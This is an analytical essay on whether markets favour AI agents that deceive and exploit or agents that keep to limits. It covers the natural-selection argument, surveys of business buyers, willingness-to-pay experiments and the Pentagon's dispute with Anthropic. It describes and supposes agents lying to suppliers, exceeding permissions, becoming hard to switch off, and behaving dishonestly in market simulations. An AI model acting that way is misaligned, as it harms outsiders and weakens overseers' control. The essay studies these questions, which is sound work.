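# Do markets reward aggressive or compliant AI agents? The evidence so far

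## The claim and what would count as evidence

An AI agent is a language model that acts on someone's behalf over many steps, using tools, money or messages. Agents already shop for their users and write product listings for sellers, and they are starting to trade with one another. People and firms choose among competing agents, so some agents get more customers than others.

Some AI researchers expect market competition to favour agents that deceive, exploit and gather power, rather than agents that keep to limits. Others expect the opposite, because customers choose what to buy and most would rather not buy a product that cheats. In its simplest form, the question is whether an agent that uses every advantage, including lying when it helps, gains more customers than an equally able agent that costs the same but holds back.

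### The argument from natural selection

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) makes the fullest case for the pessimistic answer. Dan Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for evolution by natural selection: individuals differ, later individuals resemble earlier ones, and some spread more than others. None of these conditions requires genes, and Hendrycks argues that AI systems meet all three.

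AI systems vary because many developers build them and many customers adapt them. In one hypothetical case, firms give their agents broad goals, such as planning a marketing campaign, along with side-constraints such as "don't lie" or "don't break the law". Less responsible firms loosen the constraint to "don't get caught breaking the law". Anyone with access to two agents can check whether they differ by giving both the same task, with the same temptation to cheat, and counting how often each one cheats.

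Later systems also inherit traits from earlier ones. Any resemblance between successive versions counts as inheritance here. A developer may adjust last year's model, imitate a rival's, or train a new one from scratch with the same architecture, data and training environments. Independent researchers can observe some of the resemblance by running an old and a new version on the same tasks, but they can rarely tell why a trait persisted because they seldom see how the developer trained either version.

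Sales, subscriptions and hours of use show that some systems spread more than others. Hendrycks calls the degree of spread "fitness" and points out that successful systems tend to spread further, because suppliers keep improving what sells and competitors copy it, as other platforms copied TikTok's short clips.

So far the argument would apply to almost any product. Hendrycks's own list of things that evolve in this way includes car designs, musical genres and legal systems. The three conditions don't determine which traits spread, so the argument needs a further premise that selfish traits help an AI system to spread.

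His main reason for believing it is that an agent that will never break the law has fewer options than one that merely avoids getting caught. The second agent may obey the law on most days, but it comes out ahead when a hidden breach would be profitable. He adds that an agent may also succeed by appearing more useful than it is, by becoming so embedded in daily operations that nobody wants to switch it off, or by gathering resources that make it better at its owner's tasks.

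*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) gives a shorter version of the argument, in which buyers often pick whatever is most useful and convenient right now and give little thought to the long-term consequences, even for themselves. In the same passage, the unprincipled business has an advantage on the condition that misconduct is highly lucrative and difficult to detect. If so, the advantage should shrink as detection improves and penalties rise. A buyer who fears a lawsuit might pay extra for an agent that lacks the dangerous options.

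Sales data can't show whether the premise about selfish traits is true. Researchers have to infer that by comparing agents, and this premise is the main point of disagreement. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine*, grant the three conditions but doubt that selection will favour selfishness, because the people doing the selecting may prefer docility and obedience, as dog breeders often have. One of their examples is aviation, where safety improved amid fierce competition. Airlines advertise their safety records, and the security failures that came to light after the 1988 Lockerbie bombing contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy. They credit regulation as well as passengers' preferences. But air disasters are among the most visible product failures, while the argument about options concerns misconduct that stays hidden, such as a small lie to a supplier.

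### Selfish, obedient and restrained

"Selfish" has a technical sense in this debate. Hendrycks uses it for behaviour that spreads an AI system or its information, often at others' expense, whether or not the system intends anything. A lion that kills a rival's cubs is selfish in this sense, but not wicked. Hendrycks and colleagues apply the word to an AI system that automates a task and leaves people jobless, and to one so charming that its users would object to switching it off.

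That definition is too broad to test the claim. Under it, a bookkeeping agent that wins every customer through accurate work and displaces human bookkeepers has behaved selfishly. Success then almost guarantees the label "selfish", so no sales figure could count against the theory. A fair test needs traits that an observer can identify before knowing who won, such as lying, exploiting a weaker party or exceeding permissions. Here, an "aggressive" agent is one with those traits.

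Autonomy is also distinct from aggression. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) cites Hendrycks for the view that competition between laboratories and between countries is selecting for AI systems that are more agentic and autonomous, and therefore more dangerous. That may be true, but an agent can work alone and still follow every rule, so strong demand for autonomous agents would not show whether markets reward aggression.

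The opposite of aggression is harder to name. "Compliant" is the usual word, and it runs together two kinds of good behaviour that may conflict. Every agent has a principal, the person or firm it works for, usually its buyer or user. Its actions also affect outsiders, meaning everyone else: suppliers, rivals, the principal's own customers, bystanders. Obedience means doing what the principal asks, within the permissions given. Restraint means keeping to honesty, law and fair dealing towards outsiders, even at a cost to the principal. An agent can have either without the other, as an agent that buys supplies for a café might show:

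| | Restrained towards outsiders | Unrestrained towards outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| **Obedient to the principal** | The owner asks for cheaper coffee beans. The agent bargains with true figures and stays within budget. | The owner asks for cheaper beans by any means. The agent invents a rival offer and gets the discount. |
| **Disobedient to the principal** | The owner asks for fake five-star reviews. The agent declines to write them. | The owner asks only for a price comparison. The agent places an order anyway and gives the supplier false credit details. |

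Three of these four agents could count as compliant. The agent that invents a rival offer complies with its owner, the one that declines to write reviews complies with the law, and the honest bargainer complies with both. A manager who tells an interviewer that her company wants "compliant AI" may mean any of the three.

The ambiguity matters because many buyers could have reason to want an agent that obeys them and is aggressive towards everyone else. Boudry and Friederich mention a parallel in dog breeding. Breeders selected some fighting dogs to be vicious towards other animals, or towards people other than their guardian, and such a dog is both obedient and dangerous.

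*Toolflation* (2026) studies a market in which agents could behave like this. Seller agents rewrite the descriptions of real software tools, buyer agents choose a tool from the descriptions alone, and the researchers score each choice against the tool's recorded outputs. The sellers get a neutral instruction, because the experiment tests whether competition alone leads them to mislead. A seller agent can exaggerate in this market without disobeying anyone. Its principal gains a customer, while the buyer agent and its user get a tool that may not answer their question.

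The original claim therefore splits into two, one about agents that deceive their own principals and one about agents that deceive outsiders. An agent that deceives its principal harms the person who decides whether to keep it. If it deceives outsiders instead, that person may profit and never learn of the deception. Customers could punish the first kind of deception and reward the second, so evidence about one would be a poor guide to the other.

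### A four-part test

In an appendix, Hendrycks states the conditions for natural selection more exactly, following the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith. Individuals must vary in some trait Z. Z must covary positively with the quantity of information that individuals leave behind, which for AI agents means roughly that those with more of Z leave more copies or imitators on average. (The appendix says only "covariance"; a negative one would mean that selection works against the trait.) Z itself must partly cause this covariance. And the variation must carry over from one generation to the next.

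The clause about causal role does a lot of work. It rules out cases in which a trait merely accompanies success. Translated into market terms, the conditions become a test with four parts. Evidence for the claim must show that:

1. agents differ in the trait, on some measure of their behaviour;
2. some agents have more market success than others, on a measure such as sales, renewals or profit;
3. the trait and the success go together when capability and price are equal;
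4. the success carries into later agents, through copying, imitation or training.

Measuring an agent's success takes more than counting sales. *Evaluation of Agents under Simulated AI Marketplace Dynamics* (2026) proposes tracking how much users benefit over time, how many stay with an agent, and how they switch between agents. These measures can conflict. An agent that oversells itself may win the first month's subscription but lose the renewal, so a study that stops at the first purchase would make deception look profitable.

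Most of the evidence has trouble showing that a trait caused an agent's success, because a confounder, or third factor, could have produced the apparent link. The obvious one is capability. Hendrycks's own historical evidence has this problem. He contrasts Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997 by following rules that people could inspect, with AlphaZero, which learned several games by playing against itself and is far harder to interpret. From cases like this, he concludes that competition has been eroding safety. But this comparison is about opacity rather than aggression, and AlphaZero was also the much stronger and more general player. The comparison shows developers giving up transparency to get performance, which is a serious worry, but it doesn't show whether anyone would choose an opaque system over a transparent one of equal strength.

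Distribution can also confound the link. Microsoft's Internet Explorer, another of Hendrycks's examples, had an advantage for years because some websites required it and users could not remove it, so its market share in that period was weak evidence of what people liked.

Holding capability equal can also hide the effect being tested. According to the argument about options, an agent gets better results because it is willing to cheat. If a researcher compares only agents with identical results, that advantage disappears from the data. Researchers should instead match agents on what they can do when both follow the rules, and let their results differ, since the extra profit from cheating is part of what the claim predicts.

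The survey *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) distinguishes an agent's dispositions from its capabilities but warns that the two may not be fully independent. An agent might become deceptive only once it can deceive reliably, so comparing two equally weak agents could miss a tendency that appears in stronger ones.

The survey also distinguishes selection from competition, because competitive pressure can exist where nothing adapts. An invented example shows why inheritance matters. Suppose pushy and restrained agents each hold half of a market, and customers' choices make the pushy ones grow by 10 per cent relative to the others in every product generation. If each generation builds on the last, pushy agents hold about 72 per cent after ten generations. If developers start afresh each time with an even mix, the pushy share reaches about 52 per cent within a generation and then falls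 back to half. Traits can be inherited through a developer's decisions as well as through copying, and Hendrycks counts even deliberate choices made under competitive pressure as natural selection.

Some findings would count against the claim. Restrained agents might gain customers when capability and price are equal. Aggressive agents might earn more at first, then lose the gain to cancellations, fines or partners who refuse to deal with them. Or developers might keep removing a profitable but aggressive trait from later versions, which would prevent those versions from inheriting it for as long as developers kept doing so. The weight of such findings depends on what the buyers knew. If customers leave after discovering a deception, that shows exposed deception hurts business, but it is little evidence about undiscovered deception, which worries Hendrycks most.

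Much of the evidence that sounds relevant supports neither answer. A report that an agent lied or broke into a system shows that the behaviour exists, but not whether it brought in customers. Rising sales of a model that is both more capable and less scrupulous than its predecessor are consistent with either answer. So is a survey in which managers ask for "trustworthy" agents, unless it is clear from the question whom the agents should be trustworthy towards.

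### What each kind of evidence can prove

Few studies could satisfy all four parts at once, so the case for or against has to combine different kinds of evidence. These are listed below from strongest to weakest, judged by how much a clear result would reveal about real markets. The order would be different for a narrower question. For example, a good simulation is a better place to start than a sales record for finding out whether competition can produce deceit at all.

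The first kind of evidence is field data, meaning records of agents or other automated systems at work in a real market. Ideally, these include prices or profits from before and after firms adopted the systems, and from similar firms that did not. Field data involve real money, and a long enough record may show rivals copying a success. However, firms choose whether to adopt, so those that do may be larger or better run. The researcher also often has to guess what their software is doing.

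Purchases, renewals and cancellations rank next. They show revealed preference, which is what buyers' choices imply about what they want. But customers buy capability, price, brand and conduct as a package, and there is rarely a reliable record of which one led them to cancel.

A user experiment can separate those. Researchers randomly assign people to versions of a system that differ in one behaviour and compare what the people do. This is the cleanest way to establish the link between trait and success with everything else equal. But these experiments are less realistic than a market, because sessions are short, the stakes are usually small, and a participant who rates a system highly has not yet paid for it.

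Training experiments are the most direct test of inheritance. Researchers reward agents for success, use those rewards to shape the next agents, and check whether deception or exploitation becomes more common. They also define success. If they reward sales and ignore complaints, the result applies to markets that do the same, and we would still need evidence that real markets do.

In a market simulation, agents trade in an artificial setting, often with no change to the underlying models. Simulations have a great advantage for this question because the researcher knows the truth and can identify lies that buyers missed. In real purchase data, a buyer who missed a lie would look like a satisfied customer. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* observes that it is difficult to make a simulation accurate enough to predict anything while keeping it simple enough to analyse.

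Dishonest sellers may do better in a simulation than they would among people if the artificial buyers are poor at spotting bad incentives. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) simulated markets in which expert sellers know more than their customers, using GPT-5.1 in the one-shot version. The agents behaved dishonestly both by default and when told to maximise their own economic position, so a model can be dishonest before any market selection has taken place. The simulated customers did not infer sellers' intentions from their markups, as standard economic theory says they should, and business concentrated on single experts far more than in comparable data from human participants.

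Surveys rank last because they record stated preferences, which buyers don't have to act on. A manager who says she values honesty most may still renew the contract of an agent that saves money by misleading suppliers, and she cannot report a deception she never noticed. Surveys can still show what buyers believe they are choosing between. The most informative answers are the unflattering ones, since a manager has little reason to falsely claim that she wants an agent that bends the rules.

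## What companies say they want when they choose a model

Tully, Redfern and colleagues (2025), in *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise*, estimate that companies spent about $37 billion on generative AI that year. Spending on that scale could give business buyers a lot of influence over which agents spread. Most surveys of these buyers come from venture capital firms that own stakes in AI developers, or from vendors that sell security and control software. Their figures still have some value, but the sponsors' interests influence which questions they ask and which answers they advertise.

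### Two Menlo surveys with different rankings

Menlo Ventures' *2024: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* contains the result that looks best for restrained agents. Menlo is an American venture capital firm that invests in Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. It surveyed 600 IT decision-makers at US companies with 50 or more employees between 24 September and 8 October 2024. Respondents most often cited "security and safety considerations" (46 per cent) as a reason for moving to a new language model, followed by price (44), performance (42) and expanded capabilities (41).

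Security and safety came first by a small margin. The four figures add up to 173 per cent, so respondents could evidently give several reasons, and someone who cared mainly about performance may have ticked safety as well. Even with a random sample of 600, each figure would have a margin of error of about four percentage points, so the order could be due to chance. Menlo also split model quality into two answers, performance and capabilities. If 5 per cent of respondents chose capabilities without also choosing performance, a single answer covering both would have ranked above security and safety.

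When Menlo asked the same people how they select AI applications rather than the underlying models, only 1 per cent mentioned price. They cared most about measurable value (30 per cent) and a good fit with their industry (26 per cent). Price seems unlikely to matter to almost half of these buyers when they choose a model and to almost none of them when they choose an application, so some of the gap probably comes from how Menlo asked.

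A second Menlo survey appears to reverse the ranking. For its *2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update* (2025), Menlo questioned 150 technical decision-makers between 30 June and 10 July 2025, all at companies with at least 5,000 employees or startups that had raised at least $5 million. Menlo concluded that companies switch models "for performance, not price", but its text gives no percentages for the reasons. *Changing of the guard*, an article about the survey on the German technology site heise, reports that 61 per cent named performance as a reason for switching provider, 36 per cent price, and 22 per cent security and compliance.

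It would be easy to conclude that buyers stopped caring about safety within nine months. However, the two surveys differ in too many ways to support that:

- The 2024 sample included IT managers at fairly small companies. The 2025 sample combined very large companies with well-funded startups, where the person choosing the model is often the engineer who has to build something with it.
- The answer options changed. "Security and safety" became "security and compliance", and "performance" in 2025 may have absorbed people who would have chosen "expanded capabilities" a year earlier.
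- The three percentages for 2025 add up to 119, against 173 for the four in 2024. If respondents gave fewer reasons each, a concern that many of them held but few ranked first would have dropped most.
- It is unclear who answered. Only 11 per cent of the 2025 sample had switched vendor in the previous year, which is 16 or 17 people. If the question went only to them, the 61 per cent who named performance were about ten people. If it went to everyone, most were guessing what would make them switch.

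Companies may also have strict security requirements even when few cite security as a reason for switching models. Many large companies put suppliers through a security review before comparing their products. If every model on the shortlist has passed, nobody will name security as the reason for picking one of them, even though a model that failed would have been ruled out. Surveys of reasons for switching therefore miss requirements that every shortlisted model meets.

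Few respondents to the 2025 survey had changed supplier. Sixty-six per cent had upgraded to a newer model from the same vendor, and 23 per cent had changed nothing. Within a month of Claude 4's release, 45 per cent of Anthropic's users were on Claude Sonnet 4, while the share on Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 83 to 16 per cent. So if a vendor's next model were more aggressive than its last, many customers would receive it through a routine upgrade, without comparing it with a rival's. The vendor's choices would then matter more than competition between vendors, at least in the short run.

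### Why Anthropic gained customers

Anthropic presents itself as a developer that takes safety unusually seriously, and it gained many business customers in 2024 and 2025. The surveys, even those by Anthropic's own investor, give little evidence that these customers chose it for safety.

Menlo Ventures estimated that Anthropic's share of the enterprise market rose from 12 per cent in 2023 to 24 per cent in 2024. It explained that some companies had left GPT-4 when Claude 3.5 Sonnet became the best model available. By late 2025, Tully and colleagues credited Anthropic's lead to programming, where they estimated its share at 54 per cent and OpenAI's at 21 per cent. They surveyed 495 US decision-makers between 7 and 25 November 2025.

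A survey by Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm that invests in Anthropic's rival OpenAI, supports a similar explanation. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026) reports the responses of 100 executives at vice-president level or above. All worked for companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue that were in the Global 2000, a list of the world's largest public companies. The executives said they used Anthropic's models for software development and data analysis because of the company's rapid progress since the second half of 2024. Of the Anthropic customers surveyed, 75 per cent had one of its newest models, Sonnet 4.5 or Opus 4.5, in production, which also suggests that they were paying for capability.

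The two investors agree on why Anthropic grew but disagree on who is ahead:

| Survey | What it estimates | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Menlo Ventures, autumn 2024 | Enterprise market share | 24% | 34% | not given |
| Menlo Ventures, summer 2025 | Share of production use | 32% | 25% | 20% |
| Tully and colleagues (Menlo), November 2025 | Share of spending on models | 40% | 27% | 21% |
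| Wang and colleagues (a16z), January 2026 | Share of large companies' spending | not given | about 56% | not given |

Each investor found that the company it partly owns is in the lead. Differences in method could explain this without any dishonesty. Menlo weights its answers by the scale of applications at both startups and established companies, while a16z left out startups, and coding startups are heavy users of Claude. Wang and colleagues also cite a panel of about 1,000 companies from the data firm Yipit, in which roughly 85 per cent used OpenAI and nearly 55 per cent used Anthropic. These figures count every company that uses a product, however little it spends. When two surveys a couple of months apart can put OpenAI at 27 and 56 per cent, we can't learn much about a model's conduct from small changes in share.

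In the a16z survey, 65 per cent of executives preferred established software vendors when those vendors had a suitable product, citing trust in the supplier, integration with existing systems and simpler procurement. Microsoft was the main beneficiary. More than a third preferred closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. Their reasons were the rapid improvement in quality, their companies' lack of AI staff and, to the surveyors' surprise, data security. None of these answers concerns whether an agent deals honestly with people outside the company.

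The sample is also not random. An outside firm picked the executives from its own database, and only those whose companies were already deploying AI could take part. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this may over-represent advanced adopters. The survey therefore excluded companies that had avoided AI because they distrusted it, and their answers would be especially relevant here.

### What buyers require of agents

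Surveys of how companies choose models are only partial evidence of what they want from agents. Tully and colleagues found that in November 2025 only 16 per cent of deployments at established companies and 27 per cent at startups were true agents. The rest used a model within a fixed sequence of steps. A buyer choosing a model to summarise documents has no particular reason to ask how it would behave if it could spend the company's money.

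A 2026 survey by Caylent, a cloud services company, found that 98 per cent of the enterprise leaders it surveyed would let agents change live systems on their own under specific conditions, according to RCPmag's *Enterprise AI Agents Move into Production* (2026). The other 2 per cent said no safeguards would be enough. Since "specific conditions" could include almost anything, the 98 per cent probably includes both enthusiasts and people who would require human approval for every step.

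Caylent also reported that 83 per cent of respondents ranked stronger guardrails equal to or above model intelligence as a way to speed up adoption. This figure combines respondents who ranked guardrails higher with those who ranked the two equally, so it doesn't show how many would accept a weaker model in return for better controls. The guardrails included approval gates, security scanning, automated tests, explanations, audit logs, policy limits and the ability to undo an agent's changes.

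Other vendors report demand for what they sell. Okta, which sells software for managing digital identities, studied 150 enterprise respondents for *AI agent security is now a priority for enterprise buyers* (2026) and concluded that companies won't automate at the expense of security. Jitterbit, which sells software for connecting business systems, put accountability at the top of buyers' requirements in *'AI Accountability' tops list of enterprise requirements for new AI tools*. More usefully, it also reported something people did: 39 per cent of business leaders had given up building their own agents in favour of ready-made ones, which Jitterbit attributes to worries about security. Investors have similar interests. Tully and colleagues predicted that explaining and governing agents' decisions would go mainstream in 2026, and said a company in Menlo's portfolio would become more important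 as a result.

Research by people without a product to sell is scarcer, but its findings are similar. *Agentic Business Process Management* (2025) reports interviews with practitioners about using agents in business processes. The interviewees wanted audit logs, data retention, transparency, security, and adherence to company policy and regulation. They also recommended adjustable autonomy, with more freedom for low-risk tasks and tighter limits on system changes or messages to people outside the company.

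*Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) surveyed 306 practitioners and held 20 in-depth interviews with teams that had deployed agents. It is probably the best evidence on what companies do with agents, as opposed to what they say they want. According to a summary of the results in *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026), in 68 per cent of cases an agent took at most ten steps before a human had to intervene, and 74 per cent relied mainly on people to evaluate its work. So companies were limiting what agents did without supervision, which took some staff time.

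Practitioners limited autonomy mainly for the sake of reliability, because agents at the time made too many mistakes when they worked alone for long. Agents have improved a good deal since that survey, and a company that checks every tenth step of an error-prone agent's work may check every hundredth once errors become rare. Demand for control might therefore fall as agents become more capable, unless buyers also worry about what a highly capable agent would do with the extra freedom.

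Many companies have also deployed agents without the controls that buyers call essential. The market research firm IDC (2026) found that 60 per cent of security leaders lacked basic controls to contain agents and 35 per cent could not shut down a rogue agent after deployment. Deloitte found that about 80 per cent of the organisations it surveyed lacked mature governance for agents, which it defines as clear limits on what an agent may decide alone, real-time monitoring, and a full record of its actions. In the Cloud Security Alliance's *Enterprise AI Security Starts with AI Agents* (2026), which the security vendor Zenity commissioned, respondents reported that agents often exceeded their intended permissions in routine operations.

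The true gap may be smaller, because IDC and Deloitte both advise companies on these matters and "mature" is a demanding standard. But the direction of the gap is what we would expect if buyers sincerely want control and often go without it when a deadline approaches. Good controls may also not have been on sale yet. Telling these explanations apart would require data on companies that could have bought the controls and chose not to.

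### Whom the safety protects

All these surveys use words such as "safety", "security", "control" and "trust", often without defining them. When they do give definitions, these usually concern the buyer's own interests. In 2024, a16z reported that control was one of the main reasons companies adopted open models, and defined it as keeping proprietary data secure and understanding why a model produces certain outputs. Two years later, the executives gave data security as one of their reasons for preferring closed models, so the same concern for their own data led buyers to opposite products.

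Protection for the buyer and protection for outsiders sometimes coincide. A hospital that keeps its records secure protects its patients as well as itself. But the café's agent that invents a rival offer could satisfy most of what business buyers ask for:

| What the buyer requires | What that prevents | Could the café's lying agent pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Data security | Leaks of the café's accounts | Yes |
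| Limits on permissions | Purchases over budget, access to the wrong systems | Yes, if it may email suppliers |
| Human approval | Actions that the owner rejects | Yes, if the owner approves the lie |
| An audit log | Uncertainty about what the agent did | Yes, though the log could later be evidence against the owner |
| Legal compliance | Fines and lawsuits | Only if the lie is legal or nobody enforces the law |
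| Honesty towards outsiders | The lie itself | No |

The first four requirements mostly ensure that the agent obeys its owner, but they may also encourage restraint indirectly. An owner who has to approve a false statement can't claim later that the agent acted alone, and a supplier's lawyer may demand to see the audit log. Such logs could also make hidden misconduct easier to detect, but only if someone other than the owner can read them.

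Legal compliance is the requirement that comes closest to restraint, and how close depends on the law. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) analyzes the incentives theoretically. A developer first chooses how much to invest in the safety of its AI model. Several companies then bargain with it over access fees and decide how much to spend on additional safety training before competing with one another in their own market. The paper assumes that safety failures cost these companies money but cost the developer nothing directly, so the companies have a reason to pay the developer for a safer AI model or to improve it themselves.

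The mechanism is plausible for leaks, breakdowns and lawsuits, which all hurt the company that deploys the model. It applies much less to harm that only affects outsiders. If a supplier never discovers that the café's agent lied, the café loses nothing and has no financial reason to pay for honesty. In this economic model, a company's willingness to pay for safety is a reliable sign of restraint only to the extent that liability rules make harm to others expensive.

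Surveys could also ask the people who are affected by a model but don't choose it. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026) does this for recruitment, where the employer buys the AI system and the applicant is subject to its decisions. Each respondent saw pairs of hiring systems and chose one from each pair. The systems varied randomly in whether a human made the final decision and whether they included an explanation, a human alternative from the start, a human review after rejection, or an independent bias audit. An employer answering a procurement survey might never think of the last three, since applicants benefit most from them. But because applicants don't choose the system, their preferences affect the market only if employers fear losing good candidates or the law intervenes.

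### What people would pay for

In a choice experiment, unlike in an ordinary survey, buyers who want safety have to give something up for it. The researcher shows people two products with randomly varied features and prices, asks which they would choose, and uses many such choices to estimate how much more they would pay for each feature.

Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, ran such an experiment with 1,999 American users of AI assistants in June 2026. Each made six choices between two hypothetical subscriptions, or neither. The subscriptions differed in monthly price, in whether humans reviewed conversations, in whether the provider trained its models on them, and in whether answers contained sponsored content. Zou assumed that the appeal U of a subscription was

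U = β₁ × Review + β₂ × Training + β₃ × Ads + β₄ × Price + ε

where each β measures how strongly a feature affects people's choices and ε stands for everything else. Dividing β₁ by β₄ gives the monthly price increase that would put people off as much as human review does.

Avoiding human review was worth $11.20, avoiding sponsored answers $6.46, and avoiding training on conversations $2.97. The value of avoiding human review was $15.24 for highly sensitive tasks and $9.45 for tasks that were not sensitive. Price was still the most common main reason for a choice, at 38 per cent.

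These are prices for privacy and loyalty. Someone who pays to avoid sponsored answers wants an assistant that works for its user rather than an advertiser, but that preference doesn't show how they want it to treat third parties. The largest sum is for a guarantee against human review, which may even put third parties at risk. Human review is one way for a provider to notice that a customer is using its assistant to defraud someone, so the guarantee protects fraudsters' secrets as well as honest customers'.

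The choices were also hypothetical. More than 80 per cent of Zou's respondents were concerned about how companies use their conversations, but only 18 per cent had ever paid for a plan with better privacy. Zou attributes much of this gap to ignorance, since about 60 per cent didn't know whether their assistant trained on what they wrote. The dollar amounts are therefore better for comparing features than for predicting what a provider could charge.

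Bidding experiments can use real money. *PRISM-X* (2026) had participants talk to four AI models and state the most they would pay for a weekly subscription to each. The study then picked one of the models at random, and only participants who had bid at least its cost price could buy access, at that price. Someone who bids £5 for a model that costs £4 pays £4, so bidding less than the subscription is worth to you has no advantage, and bidding more risks a bad purchase. *PRISM-X* studied personalisation, but the same method would work equally well for a model that refuses to deceive.

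In *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (2026), participants bid for a label guaranteeing that an AI service would not leak their data. The average bid was close to what economic theory recommends, and people who used the personalised service tended to overpay. This suggests that at least some buyers will pay for security when they can be certain of getting it. But real security labels rarely rule out every leak, and it is hard to imagine one that could guarantee an agent's honesty in every future negotiation.

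Researchers have studied control less, and the available experiments don't measure what people would give up for it. In *Controllable Complementarity* (2025), people played a cooperative game with an AI partner whose behaviour they could adjust, one with fixed behaviour, and one whose settings they could not see. They played three rounds with each, then chose a partner for a tenth round. Most chose the adjustable partner, and the preference held after the researchers accounted for the scores achieved with each. So people seem to like control for its own sake, not only because it helps them win.

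In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) asked 289 American adults to each judge nine tasks for an AI agent, from a pool of 45, and to state what they would pay for the agent as a one-off purchase and as a subscription. In their written answers, many wanted the agent to do most of the work while they kept oversight or the final say. But the researchers didn't offer the same agent with and without that final say at different prices, so the study doesn't show how much people would pay to keep it. Expected savings were associated with a greater willingness to delegate, but concern about privacy was not, once the researchers adjusted for other factors.

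An older German study, *AI-Ethics by Design* (2021), came closer to testing a trade-off. It described imaginary AI systems that had or lacked each of seven features: explainability, fairness, security, accountability, accuracy, privacy and control. For example, one system offered control without accuracy, and another offered the reverse. Fairness could matter to outsiders, but the study left out price, and its respondents were members of the public rather than companies choosing a supplier.

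No experiment appears to have measured how much performance or money a company would give up for a more controllable agent, or what any buyer would pay for one that treats outsiders honestly. Researchers could measure both by asking purchasing managers to choose between pairs of agents that differ in price, success rate, approval controls, and whether they will mislead a supplier to get a discount. Managers would not have to say outright that they want an agent that lies, because the agent that lies would also save them money. The researchers could vary the saving to find out how large it must be before managers accept the lie.

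## The Pentagon's demand for a model with fewer limits

In 2026, the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, chose a contract with no restrictions beyond the law over a model it rated highly. It then tried to stop many other buyers from dealing with the model's developer, Anthropic. The department did this with powers that no company has, which makes the other buyers' reactions hard to interpret.

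### The two limits Anthropic kept

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and the Pentagon later adopted Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work. Judge Rita Lin recounts the history in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). The Pentagon's terms were already looser than a commercial customer's, allowing offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. But they prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine rather than a person decides whom to kill.

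In autumn 2025, the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department wanted to replace all of Anthropic's restrictions with a right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every departmental contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause.

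Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. By Anthropic's account, which the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and said that other vendors had never raised such concerns. He gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, the department would declare it a supply-chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Lin pointed out that the two threats conflict, because one treats the company as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

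OpenAI says its contracts have limits, although Hegseth's remark suggests that Anthropic's rivals had accepted everything. OpenAI announced a deal with the department at about the time the talks with Anthropic collapsed. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI stated in July that its contracts exclude mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions. The first two sound much like Anthropic's limits. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei dismissed the safeguards in OpenAI's deal as "safety theater".

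Who is right depends on the wording of the contracts. A clause that bans only surveillance that is already illegal adds no restriction on the department, while Anthropic wanted limits that would hold even where the law allowed the use. If OpenAI's limits are as firm as they sound, the department accepted roughly the same limits from OpenAI that it punished Anthropic for wanting, so the limits alone can't explain the punishment.

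### The penalties and the two court rulings

On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave heavy users such as the Defense Department six months to comply. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation and barred the military's contractors, suppliers and partners from doing any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defence. Anthropic replied that no punishment would change its position and that Hegseth had no authority to impose such a ban. Within days, the Treasury, the State Department and many other agencies began cutting off Claude. Yet on 4 March, a day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, the Defense Department's negotiator, Emil Michael, told Amodei by email that they were "very close" to a deal.

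The department relied on two different laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts, and they reached opposite results:

| | Federal district court, California | Federal appeals court, Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| **Law behind the designation** | A 2010 procurement law for national security systems | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| **Ruling** | 27 August: mostly for Anthropic | 25 September: for the department, 2–1 |
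| **Main reasoning** | The government retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism | The department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would build restrictions into Claude |
| **Consequence** | The designation and the wider ban on contractors were unlawful | The department may remove Claude and bar contractors from using it in departmental work |

Lin had already temporarily blocked the penalties on 26 March. She wrote then that if the department was worried about its chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude" (Michigan Public, *Judge temporarily blocks Trump administration's Anthropic ban*, 2026). In August, she noted that the two limits had been in force for two years while the government praised Claude, and that officials raised the idea of a supply-chain risk only after the dispute became public.

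In April, the appeals court refused to suspend the designation it was reviewing. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage military procurement during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) explains that the court's September ruling does not bar the rest of the federal government from using Claude.

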